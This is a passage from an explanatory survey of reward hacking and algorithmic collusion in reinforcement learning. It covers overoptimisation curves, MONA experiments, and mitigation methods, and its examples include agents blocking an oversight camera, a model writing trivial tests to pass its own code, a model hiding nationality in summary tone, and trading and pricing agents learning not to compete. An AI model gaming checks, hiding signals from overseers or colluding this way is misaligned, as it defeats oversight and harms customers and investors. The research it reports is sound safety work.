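$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$, the true reward peaks at 1 when the KL is 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. It then falls to zero at a KL of 16, while the proxy score keeps rising.

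Gao and colleagues think true reward falls mainly because the policy reaches answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better in the training data, but not once they become very long. Random errors in the reward model are not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average, so true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls.

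Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely helped. A larger policy did not make overoptimisation worse. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same KL. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, larger networks exploited the reward more often. The experiment tested only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence that large language models are safer in this respect. It also leaves out mistakes made by people, such as approving the simulated hand when it only appeared to grasp an object.

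Later work has mostly confirmed the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than its rise and fall.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The gain in true reward over the starting policy then has this limit:

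$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the maximum KL, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread in answer quality, and $p$ the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Raising $K$ above $\ln(1+2pM)$ cannot increase the largest possible gain. With $p = 0.01$ and 10,000 comparisons, this threshold is 5.3. With a million comparisons it is 9.9, but the largest possible gain is only 37% higher.

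No single distance is safe for every reward model, because the safe distance depends on the preference data. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak true reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, as predicted. Growth with $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest reward model when the preferences were noisy. The slow growth is therefore better established than the square root. They used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

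### Why true reward rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation that does not depend on language models or learned rewards. In a task with finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Each reward points in one direction through this shape. Optimisation at first moves the policy's occupancy measure in the proxy's direction, but once the measure reaches a side, it can only move along that side.

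A robot that divides its shift between two rooms shows how this can reverse progress. The owner values a full shift in the kitchen at 1 and a full shift in the bedroom at 2, but the designer has swapped the weights. With the two shares of the shift as axes, the robot starts idle and follows the steepest increase in the proxy:

| Stage | Kitchen | Bedroom | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
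| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No idle time left | 67% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End of training | 100% | 0% | 2 | 1 |

At first the robot raises both rewards by working more. Once the shift is full, it can raise the proxy reward only by moving time from the bedroom to the kitchen, which lowers the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small simulated tasks, such as grids and random networks of states, with random pairs of rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it does not estimate how often reward hacking happens in practice. The drop tended to increase with the angle between the two rewards.

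Their early-stopping rule needs an upper limit $\theta$ on that angle. Training stops when the next policy would gain too little proxy reward for the change in behaviour:

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \mu_{i+1} - \mu_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert$$

(In the full version, the right side uses only the part of the proxy reward that affects the ranking of policies.) For the robot, the angle is 37° and the threshold is 1.34. The proxy increases at a rate of 2.24 while the robot is filling its shift and 0.71 afterwards, so the rule stops training at the right moment. But the true reward is then 1.33, while a shift spent entirely in the bedroom would earn 2. Stopping early cannot lead the robot to that policy, because the proxy never favours it.

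In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the task. It has to stop as soon as any reward within the angle $\theta$ could fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. If the designer's estimate of the angle is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Hacks that take several steps

Karwowski and colleagues also found that agents with a higher discount factor had slightly larger drops, although the correlation was only 0.07. The effect of a long horizon is much clearer in tasks where an early action can weaken a later check.

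*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with an agent that pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Suppose pushing in one box takes 10 steps and earns 0.9. The agent could instead block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. If this takes 40 steps, the agent earns 1.6.

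Blocking the camera earns no reward by itself. An agent learns to do it only because training credits early actions for later rewards, the same feature that makes reinforcement learning useful for long tasks. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are necessary for the high return.

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), removes the later rewards from the objective. For an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the two objectives are:

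$$\text{ordinary: } r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\,r(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

The approval $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or another model, but must judge the action without seeing its results. MONA is therefore the same as setting the discount factor to zero and adding a reward for steps that look sensible. Unlike potential-based shaping, MONA is designed to change which policy is best.

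Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same step-by-step feedback. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, often with the same answer each time, and code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests. (The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, so that training had something to improve.)

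In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, and the model scored higher than it could have without that information. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

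In the gridworld, the agent trained with MONA did not block the camera, but agents trained with longer horizons did. When the approval contained errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with large errors, there was a horizon long enough for the agent to complete the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

The approval must not depend on what happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision in the loan task and used the result as approval for the summary, the hidden signals returned. This is a problem for hindsight feedback like that used in *RLHS*, because such feedback gives an agent a reason to influence the simulated consequences that the evaluator will see.

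MONA's main drawback is that an agent cannot learn a good plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. They considered better monitoring sufficient for the systems of early 2025, so they did not recommend MONA for them.

It also does nothing to prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that lists the expected answers to the tests. An agent can still try to make one action look better to the overseer than it is. For the box-packing robot, the designer would have to choose the length of a step carefully, since nobody can judge a single motor command lasting a fiftieth of a second. A complete fold would be easier to judge, but a step that long leaves room for more hacks within it.

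### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another approach is to keep a long horizon but penalise the agent for departing from a policy that people already trust. RLHF systems commonly subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence between the two policies' actions. Gao and colleagues found that, at any given KL divergence, the policy earned no more true reward with the penalty than without it, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

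Similar actions can lead to very different situations. If the box-packing robot changes one grip in 1,000 steps, its actions barely change on average. But if that grip jams the crate, most of the states the robot visits afterwards may be new. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore compares occupancy measures, which include the states a policy reaches.

They also replace the strict definition of hackability with a more practical one. A proxy is reasonable if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward in the situations that the trusted policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy gives less true reward than the trusted policy earned. To prevent this, the agent maximises:

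$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{trusted}})}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the proxy reward's standard deviation under the trusted policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the same penalty strength. The chi-squared divergence is:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\text{trusted}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{trusted}}(s,a)}$$

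Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations. With a $\chi^2$ of 4, the penalty is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 standard deviations. The gain in true reward is then at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1 standard deviation. With a $\chi^2$ of 16, the penalty is 2.4 and nothing guarantees an improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on RLHF and on traffic, COVID-19 and insulin tasks like those of Pan and colleagues. In all four, penalising changes in occupancy gave more true reward than penalising changes in actions. In some, they struggled to find an action penalty that prevented hacking and still allowed much improvement. The chi-squared version was also less sensitive than KL to the exact penalty strength.

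The guarantee requires an estimate of the correlation with the true reward, which is often unknown. It also becomes useless when a good new policy has to visit states that the trusted policy never reached, because $\chi^2$ is then infinite. Most importantly, the penalty cannot detect a flaw in the trusted policy. If the trusted portfolio sells insurance against crashes and its record contains no crash, profit will appear to correlate well with what the client wants, and an agent that stays close to that portfolio will keep selling the insurance.

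### Distrusting uncertain rewards

A pessimistic agent gives less weight to rewards it has reason to doubt. A simple version trains several critics and subtracts the standard deviation of their estimates from the average. If three critics all value one action at 10, and value another at 18, 12 and 3, the second has the higher average, at 11. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers the second action's score to about 3.5 and leaves the first at 10, so the agent chooses the first.

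Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the weight of a reward when disagreement is high either between critics or between the people who rate the behaviour. On small grid tasks, this method cut hacking incidents by up to 93.6%, and it kept safety violations close to zero when the ratings contained up to 30% random noise. However, the ratings came from three simulated annotators, so the noise may have been much simpler than real disagreement between people.

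The method assumes that rewards are least accurate where the critics or the annotators disagree most. This is reasonable in unfamiliar situations but fails when they all make the same mistake. If every annotator sees the same misleading camera angle, they may all approve a grasp that only looks successful, and critics trained on their answers will agree too. Pessimism can also steer the agent away from a useful action because it has little experience with it.

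### Hard limits and Lagrange multipliers

Designers can also take an important requirement out of the reward and turn it into a limit. The agent then maximises its expected reward $J_r$ while keeping an expected cost $J_c$, such as the number of falls, at or below a limit $b$. A common method trains the agent on $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the cost at each step, and adjusts the weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

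$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - b)\big)$$

If a running robot is allowed to fall 5 times per 10,000 steps but falls 50 times, the penalty for falling increases. If it falls only twice, the penalty decreases. The step size $\eta$ controls how quickly the penalty changes. An engineer no longer has to try penalties of 1, 10 and 100 to find one that works, and a client may find it easier to state an acceptable loss than a weight on variance.

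There is weaker evidence that limits reduce reward hacking than that they reduce the quantity they restrict. Singha found less hacking with uncertainty discounting than with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard method for enforcing such limits. Singha also points out that an agent can satisfy every limit and still exploit the remaining reward. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly object that constraints replace the problem of designing a reward with that of choosing the right constraints and weights.

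In Pan and colleagues' traffic task, a limit on collisions would probably not have stopped the car from parking on the ramp. A limit on waiting time would have stopped it, but the designers would have had to foresee that a car might wait there forever.

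## Trading and pricing agents that learn not to compete

Remedies for reward hacking are meant to bring an agent's behaviour closer to what its designer wants, so they do not help when the reward already matches the owner's goal and the harm falls on other people. A shop that trains an agent to set prices wants profit, and so does a fund that trains an agent to trade. If several such agents learn not to compete with each other, their owners all get the profit they want, but customers pay more or other investors trade at worse prices.

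The usual benchmark is the competitive outcome, or the Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, in which each agent does the best it can against the others' current behaviour and ignores how they might respond later. Outcomes that are better for the agents are called supra-competitive. Agents can reach them without exchanging messages because each agent's observations reflect what the others did. If a price cut today leads a rival to cut its price tomorrow, an agent with a high enough discount factor can learn from experience that price cuts reduce its long-run profit.

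### Two sellers and a price war

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) gave the first full demonstration of pricing agents learning not to compete. Two simulated firms sold similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, both firms chose one of 15 prices at the same time, knowing only the two prices from the period before. The competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged about 1.93. Each firm used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.95, choosing prices at random at first and exploring less over time.

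The researchers measured the result by the profit gain:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average profit after training, $\pi^N$ the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit, so a gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, it was 85%.

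High profits alone do not show what keeps prices up, so Calvano and colleagues forced one trained agent to cut its price for a single period, then let both agents follow their learned policies again. The other agent cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to the old prices within five to seven periods.

A firm that cuts its price usually ends up with less profit. Under the demand formula, each firm earns about 0.323 per period at a price of 1.78, where the firms often settled. A firm that cuts its price to 1.60 earns 0.355 for one period. In the next period both charge about 1.54 and earn 0.25 each, so the first period of retaliation alone wipes out more than twice the gain from the cut. Over the whole sequence, price cuts from this level lowered the cheating firm's discounted profit by 3–4% on average. More than 95% of the forced cuts to the best short-run price were unprofitable.

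Collusion weakened with more firms but did not disappear. The profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. It fell below 60% when one firm entered and left the market at random.

### Speculators that hold back

In financial markets, agents have to use noisy prices to infer what their rivals did. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which a new short-lived asset, such as an option close to expiry, trades in each period. A few speculators know what the asset will be worth. A noise trader buys and sells at random, and a group of investors ignores the news and buys more whenever the price is below the asset's usual value. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and the noise trader, but not who sent them. It sets a price that limits its inventory and its pricing errors.

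A speculator that buys $x$ units at price $p$ of an asset worth $v$ gets the reward $(v-p)\,x$. Suppose there are two speculators, the asset is worth 1 more than usual, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1. Without noise, the possible results are:

| Behaviour | Units bought by each | Rise in price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0.333 and 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.111 and 0.111 |
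| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 and 0.125 |
| Only the second holds back | 0.375 and 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.141 and 0.094 |

When both speculators hold back, each earns an eighth more, but either could earn still more by trading aggressively while the other holds back. The table also shows that collusion harms the market, since the price reflects only half of the news, compared with two thirds when the speculators compete. Dou and colleagues report that more collusion means less informative prices, larger pricing errors and lower liquidity.

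Q-learning agents earned profits above the competitive level in this market in two ways. The first relies on threats triggered by prices. The agents could see the previous price and the previous asset's value, so they could tell when the price had moved further than cautious trading would explain. When it had, they traded aggressively for about two periods before trading cautiously again. The researchers tested this by adding a random order that moved the price. A very small order had no effect on average, but larger ones set off the aggressive trading even though no speculator had deviated. When the researchers removed the previous price from the agents' observations, the profit gain fell from about 75% to zero.

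Threats work only if prices reveal deviations. When random trading is heavy, an agent cannot distinguish a rival's aggressive order from noise. Threats also fail when few investors ignore the news. The market maker then concentrates on setting an accurate price, and speculators have to trade so cautiously to protect their information that the price reveals too little about their orders.

The agents still colluded under those conditions because they shared a learning bias. Suppose aggressive trading earns 10 on average and cautious trading earns 9. After some unlucky losses, an agent's estimate for aggressive trading may fall to 8. The agent then stops choosing it, except when exploring, so the estimate stays too low. If good luck instead raises the estimate to 12, the agent keeps trading aggressively and the estimate drifts back to 10. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good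 luck, and luck affects the results of aggressive trades the most. The agents end up avoiding these trades, which benefits the speculators as a group.

More noise weakens the threats but strengthens the bias, so the profit gain was highest when noise was very low or very high. A lower discount factor also weakens the threats, because future retaliation matters less, but it has little effect on the bias.

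### Memory and the race to sell

Agents that execute large orders can also compete or hold back. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, trained pairs of agents that each had to sell 100 units over ten periods. Every sale pushes the price down for both, so each agent has a reason to sell before the other. In the competitive benchmark, each agent sells about 19 units in the first period and 4 in the last, and each agent's implementation shortfall is about 13.7. If both sell ten units in every period, the shortfall is only 13.0 each.

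Agents that had to commit to a full schedule in advance learned the competitive schedule. Agents that saw the current price, the time and their own remaining stock also stayed close to it, even with a network redesigned to make more use of the price. When the agents could also see earlier prices and their own earlier trades, both did better than the benchmark in many of the ten runs, though not as well as if they had sold evenly. Training for up to 60,000 episodes instead of 10,000 did not remove the effect. The same price can result from different sequences of trades, so an agent needs memory to infer what its rival has been doing.

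The reward in these experiments includes an extra penalty on the square of the agent's own trade, which favours even selling. Two agents that competed under this reward would have a shortfall of about 13.3, which is better than the benchmark. Agents without memory had the same penalty and stayed near 13.7, so memory clearly changed the agents' behaviour, but some of the improvement may have come from learning the reward more accurately rather than from learning not to compete.

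In a follow-up, *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) removed the penalty and tested directly for retaliation. They trained ten pairs of PPO agents with memory, and all ten pairs did better than the competitive benchmark. To find a profitable deviation, they then trained a new agent against a fixed copy of the average learned schedule. They forced one of the original agents to make that deviation's first trade, and the other agent responded by selling faster in periods two to five. In all 10,000 paired tests, the response cost the deviating agent more than the deviation would have gained it.

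This is good evidence of deterrence for the one deviation tested, but it comes from an artificial market with almost no random price movement. Ordinary levels of such movement would hide the extra sales, which were only a few hundredths of a unit. The retaliating agent's policy was also not fully optimal, because a milder response would have earned it more.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that training takes unrealistically long. Calvano and colleagues' agents typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, and Dou and colleagues' agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion. At one period per second, 20 million periods would take 231 days and 50 billion would take about 1,600 years.

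Companies can do much of this training in simulation, as Dou and colleagues point out, but an agent may then meet unfamiliar rivals. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Newer algorithms also learn faster, but the PPO agents in the execution study still trained for 40,000 episodes, or 400,000 periods. That would take 16 years in a real market with ten large orders per trading day, so collusion learned entirely from live trading seems much less likely than collusion that starts in a simulator.

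Another objection is that the result depends on how the agents explore. If exploration is limited or fades too quickly, agents may settle on high prices only because they never learned that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues' results partly address this, since the profit gain never fell below 70% across their large grid of settings. In the follow-up execution study, Koulouris and Campajola checked that agents had tried trades on both sides of the competitive amount in every period where they had a choice. The agents' joint costs also came close to the competitive level repeatedly during training. These checks make a simple lack of exploration less likely, but they do not show that the agents tried enough combinations of trades over a whole episode.

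Some apparent collusion is failed learning. Calvano and colleagues point to a 2008 study in which agents with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than agents that could punish each other, which threats cannot explain. Their own agents priced close to the competitive level when they had no memory or a low discount factor, as expected if threats sustain high prices. In about half the runs in the main setting, each agent's policy was a best response to the other's, and the average loss from imperfect play was only 0.2%.

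The first execution study contains a clear case of the opposite, in a version where each agent's immediate price impact depended only on its own trades. Agents with fixed schedules appeared to beat the competitive benchmark, but Koulouris and Campajola found that their schedules matched the competitive ones for the original cost rule. The agents had apparently not learned the difference between the two rules.

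The learning bias in Dou and colleagues' market is also a failure to learn, as they acknowledge, but it harms other investors in much the same way as deliberate restraint. When owners can choose their algorithms, it is probably less stable than restraint enforced by threats. In the two-speculator example, replacing a biased agent with a better one raises the owner's profit from 0.125 to 0.141, and the remaining biased agent does not retaliate. A threat of retaliation would remove the incentive to switch, so restraint enforced by threats is the more serious concern if owners keep improving their agents.

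Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, while the abstract of Dou and colleagues' paper rules out any agreement or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. Under their definition, agents collude when they earn profits above the competitive level and each could temporarily earn more at the others' expense. The disagreement matters in law, where the test is usually communication or shared intent, but it does not change the cost to other traders.

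### Petrol stations and the response of regulators

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and three other economists. They used detailed price records from a period when pricing software was becoming widely available. They did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted to rivals.

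Stations that choose to adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. The economists therefore used adoption across each station's brand as an instrument, reasoning that a decision at headquarters is less likely to reflect conditions at one station. In a 2020 working-paper version, adoption raised margins by 9% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted and rose by 28% if both did. The increase began about a year after adoption, which would fit gradual learning.

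This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, since better demand forecasts should also have helped stations without rivals. However, the stations' algorithms are not known to use reinforcement learning. A fixed rule that quickly matches every price cut could also discourage rivals from cutting prices.

The studies of trading agents by Dou and colleagues and by Koulouris and Campajola use only simulations. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators had shown interest in Dou and colleagues' work, and that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was developing AI tools to detect unusual trading.

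Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a company's pricing algorithm and test it in a simulated copy of its market, which is impossible with human managers. Designers could also try to train agents not to retaliate. The follow-up execution study describes a 2026 method, CURB, that penalises agents for changing their behaviour in response to past moves and adds artificial examples of unpunished deviations. CURB reduced collusion in simulated pricing and output games. Both approaches could miss agents that avoid aggressive trades because of the learning bias, since those agents do not retaliate when a rival deviates.

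## Evidence from robots, vehicles and trading systems in use

The evidence that trading agents learn to collude comes from simulated markets, and most of the reward failures described so far also happened in simulators. Outside simulation, public evidence comes from laboratory hardware, supervised field trials and routine commercial use. Researchers describe faults on laboratory robots in some detail. Reports of field trials, which run for a limited time with the developers closely involved, usually give less detail. Companies reveal the least about systems customers use every day, and hardly any publish a reward formula or a failure rate.

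### Faults on laboratory robots

Most walking policies learn in simulation before they run on a real robot. If a policy earns high reward in simulation but the real robot falls over, the usual explanation is that the simulated robot differed from the real one.

*Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining* (2025) describes a backflip by a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. The policy first learned the flip on a simplified model that treated the robot as a single rigid body. On the real robot, stretching the legs made the body harder to rotate, so the robot turned too slowly and landed on its back. After further training in a full simulation of the body and motors, the policy succeeded in nine out of ten real flips. The policy trained only on the simplified model handled trotting better than the flip. The robot stayed upright, but its typical speed error was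 0.53 metres per second, compared with 0.28 after the further training.

Small mechanical details can matter as much as a crude model of the robot's body. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) reports that policies for a small humanoid were brittle on hardware if the simulator left out backlash, the slack in the robot's linkages. With backlash included, the robot lifted its feet and stepped earlier after a push. In *ECO* (2026), stiff ankle settings combined with sensor noise made another humanoid unstable when its feet hit the ground. The researchers softened the ankles and added realistic noise and bias to the simulated sensors. These fixes changed the simulator or the low-level controller, not the reward.

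A simulator can help fix a fault only if it can reproduce that fault. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) adjusts a simulator until its sensor readings resemble those of the real robot, then retrains the policy. The method failed for a humanoid that had to walk backward. The real robot fell every time, so there were no recordings of successful backward walking to match, and no adjustment made the simulated robot fall in the same way.

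Recordings of the falls did not help either, because an unstable robot can fall in many different ways, and the policy's erratic actions made the falls harder to interpret. The policy acted erratically because its training attempts had ended as soon as the robot was about to fall, so it had rarely seen such states. The falls themselves probably came from a difference between simulation and reality.

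### Field trials with arms and cars

*Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the largest published trials of reinforcement learning with robot arms, in which 23 mobile robots sorted office waste in three buildings at various times over two years. The robots visited waste stations 3,803 times and moved items that office workers had put in the wrong bin. The reward was 1 if the robot moved a misplaced item to the correct bin and then ended the attempt, and 0 otherwise.

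Herzog and colleagues made the robot's reward for placing an item depend on where the item came from as well as where it ended up. If only the final bin had counted, a robot could have earned the reward by picking up an item that was already in the right bin and putting it back. The added condition made learning harder, because an image of an item in the gripper does not show which bin it came from, so they used a critic with a memory.

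In the best case, the robots reduced the share of wrongly sorted waste by 53%. In separate tests on difficult arrangements of waste, the best version sorted 84% of misplaced items. Herzog and colleagues list unfamiliar objects and awkward ones, such as soft crisp packets and large boxes, among the task's challenges. These are problems of learning and of changing surroundings, but the reward also had a gap. It subtracted nothing for side effects, so a robot that knocked a second item onto the floor while sorting the first would still have earned full reward.

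Trials with real cars have used different rewards. In 2018, researchers at the start-up Wayve taught a car to follow a lane on a private road by rewarding it for the distance it travelled before the safety driver took over. The reward therefore depended on the driver's judgement rather than a formula for good driving. In November 2022, a US research consortium called CIRCLES put 100 cars with human drivers and learned speed control into morning traffic on a highway near Nashville to smooth out stop-and-go waves and save fuel.

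The CIRCLES researchers later explained that a car rewarded only for saving fuel would learn to stop in the middle of the highway. They dealt with this before the trial by adding other terms to the reward and limiting the gap to the car in front. Comparing the rewards for a normal drive and a parked car would also expose this fault. Knox and colleagues made this comparison for published driving rewards.

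### Factory pilots

Factory pilots are harder to assess because much of the evidence comes from announcements. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) relays claims by AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, about a pilot production line at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. The company said its robots learned new assembly skills in tens of minutes and completed 100% of their tasks over extended operation. It did not specify the reward, describe any failures or give the number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because 50 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, while 5,000 would put the limit near 0.06%.

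AGIBOT (2026) reports 64,828 tasks with a 99.99% success rate during a six-day run at a Longcheer tablet factory in June 2026. That rate implies about six failures, which the announcement does not describe. It also does not mention reinforcement learning. It is also unclear how long the robots ran. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes continuous "24/7 prototype validation" with eight robots, which would be 144 hours over six full days, but the company reports only "more than 64 hours". The run is better evidence about AgiBot's robots than about reinforcement learning, which Amin and colleagues did use for their filmed runs in a home and a chocolate factory.

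A factory trial without reinforcement learning has clearer measurements. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that inserted and soldered cables on a live electric-motor line. Its learned controllers relied on demonstrations and corrections, with less than 20 minutes of data per task. In 5 hours and 10 minutes, the robot processed 108 motors with three cables each. Two of the 324 operations failed because the software that detects a successful insertion triggered too early and left the cable loose, which gives the reported success rate of 99.4%. If the two failures were on different motors, 98.1% of the motors had no such fault.

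Detectors like this often supply the reward when a robot learns from its own practice. If this one had, each early trigger would have rewarded the robot for a loose cable. The 0.6% error rate comes from a robot that was not rewarded for triggering the detector, and further training with the detector as the source of reward could easily have raised it.

### Walking robots in customers' hands

Boston Dynamics has sold its four-legged robot Spot for inspections in factories, mines and nuclear plants. The company's *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* explains how a software update added a learned policy to Spot's existing walking controller, which plans steps by predicting the robot's motion. The policy learned in more than a million simulations. Its reward included terms for following navigation commands, staying upright and not bumping into things. The company has not published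 the weights of these terms.

Before releasing an update, Boston Dynamics tests it on its own fleet of Spots, which together run for over 2,000 hours a week. Engineers recreate falls in simulation where they can, and use them for further training or testing. Falls that the simulator cannot reproduce, like the humanoid's backward falls, are much harder to fix this way. Spot's previous controller went hundreds of hours between falls. At one fall every 300 hours, the fleet would fall about seven times a week, so running each controller for a month would be enough to detect a halving of the fall rate. The company therefore probably has good figures, but it says only that Spot is now less likely to fall.

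The Swiss company ANYbotics makes a similar inspection robot, ANYmal. The Swiss National Science Foundation article *Robot dog ANYmal gains momentum* reports that 200 are in use and that customers include the oil company BP. According to ANYbotics' *Superior Robot Mobility*, the robot learns to walk by reinforcement learning entirely in simulation. The company lists terrain, efficiency, posture and hardware limits as training challenges but does not publish the reward it uses.

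ANYbotics publicly records faults in its release notes. *Release 23.12* describes one in which the robot's map of the ground around it could occasionally fail, so that the robot could not see stairs properly and, in the worst case, could fall down them. The update made the robot check the map and not continue onto the stairs if the check failed. The fault was in perception, so a different walking reward would not have fixed it.

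The causes of other faults are harder to identify. ANYbotics' *Release 24.07* introduced a new stair-climbing policy that reduced slips and stuck feet on uneven steps. The company does not say in the release notes whether it changed the reward, the simulated stairs or the training method, so outsiders cannot tell what was wrong with the old policy.

A later update, ANYbotics' *Release 26.06*, gives ANYmal a gait that is more careful and energy-efficient but slows some motions. Reward weights can decide this kind of trade-off. A customer with long inspection routes would probably welcome the change, but one who needs frequent inspections might not. ANYbotics advises operators to watch the first few missions after the update because the robot may approach narrow spaces differently and need new waypoints.

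The public evidence on driverless taxis concerns the whole vehicle. Waymo publishes crash rates, but these depend on its sensors, maps and rules as well as on any learned policy. The company has not published the rewards used to train the software in its deployed taxis.

### Trading agents at banks and brokers

Financial firms reveal even less. In July 2017 the *Financial Times* reported that JPMorgan was using a program called LOXM to execute client orders in European shares. LOXM had learned from billions of real and simulated trades and was designed to trade quickly at the best price. The bank said LOXM had done better than existing methods in trials, but published no data that outsiders could check. In 2018 researchers at JPMorgan wrote that the bank was running its second reinforcement learning engine for placing orders. They discussed the difficulties of designing such agents but gave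 no record of failures in use.

RBC Capital Markets launched Aiden, an execution system based on deep reinforcement learning, in October 2020. Its first algorithm aimed to match the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of all shares traded during the order. A later one aimed to match the market price when the order arrived, the benchmark used in implementation shortfall. RBC has disclosed these benchmarks but not the full reward functions or any failures.

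A reward based only on VWAP would have a known weakness. If a buying agent pays an average of $p_a$, other buyers pay $p_o$, and the agent accounts for a share $s$ of all trading, the measured cost is:

$$p_a - \text{VWAP} = (1-s)(p_a - p_o)$$

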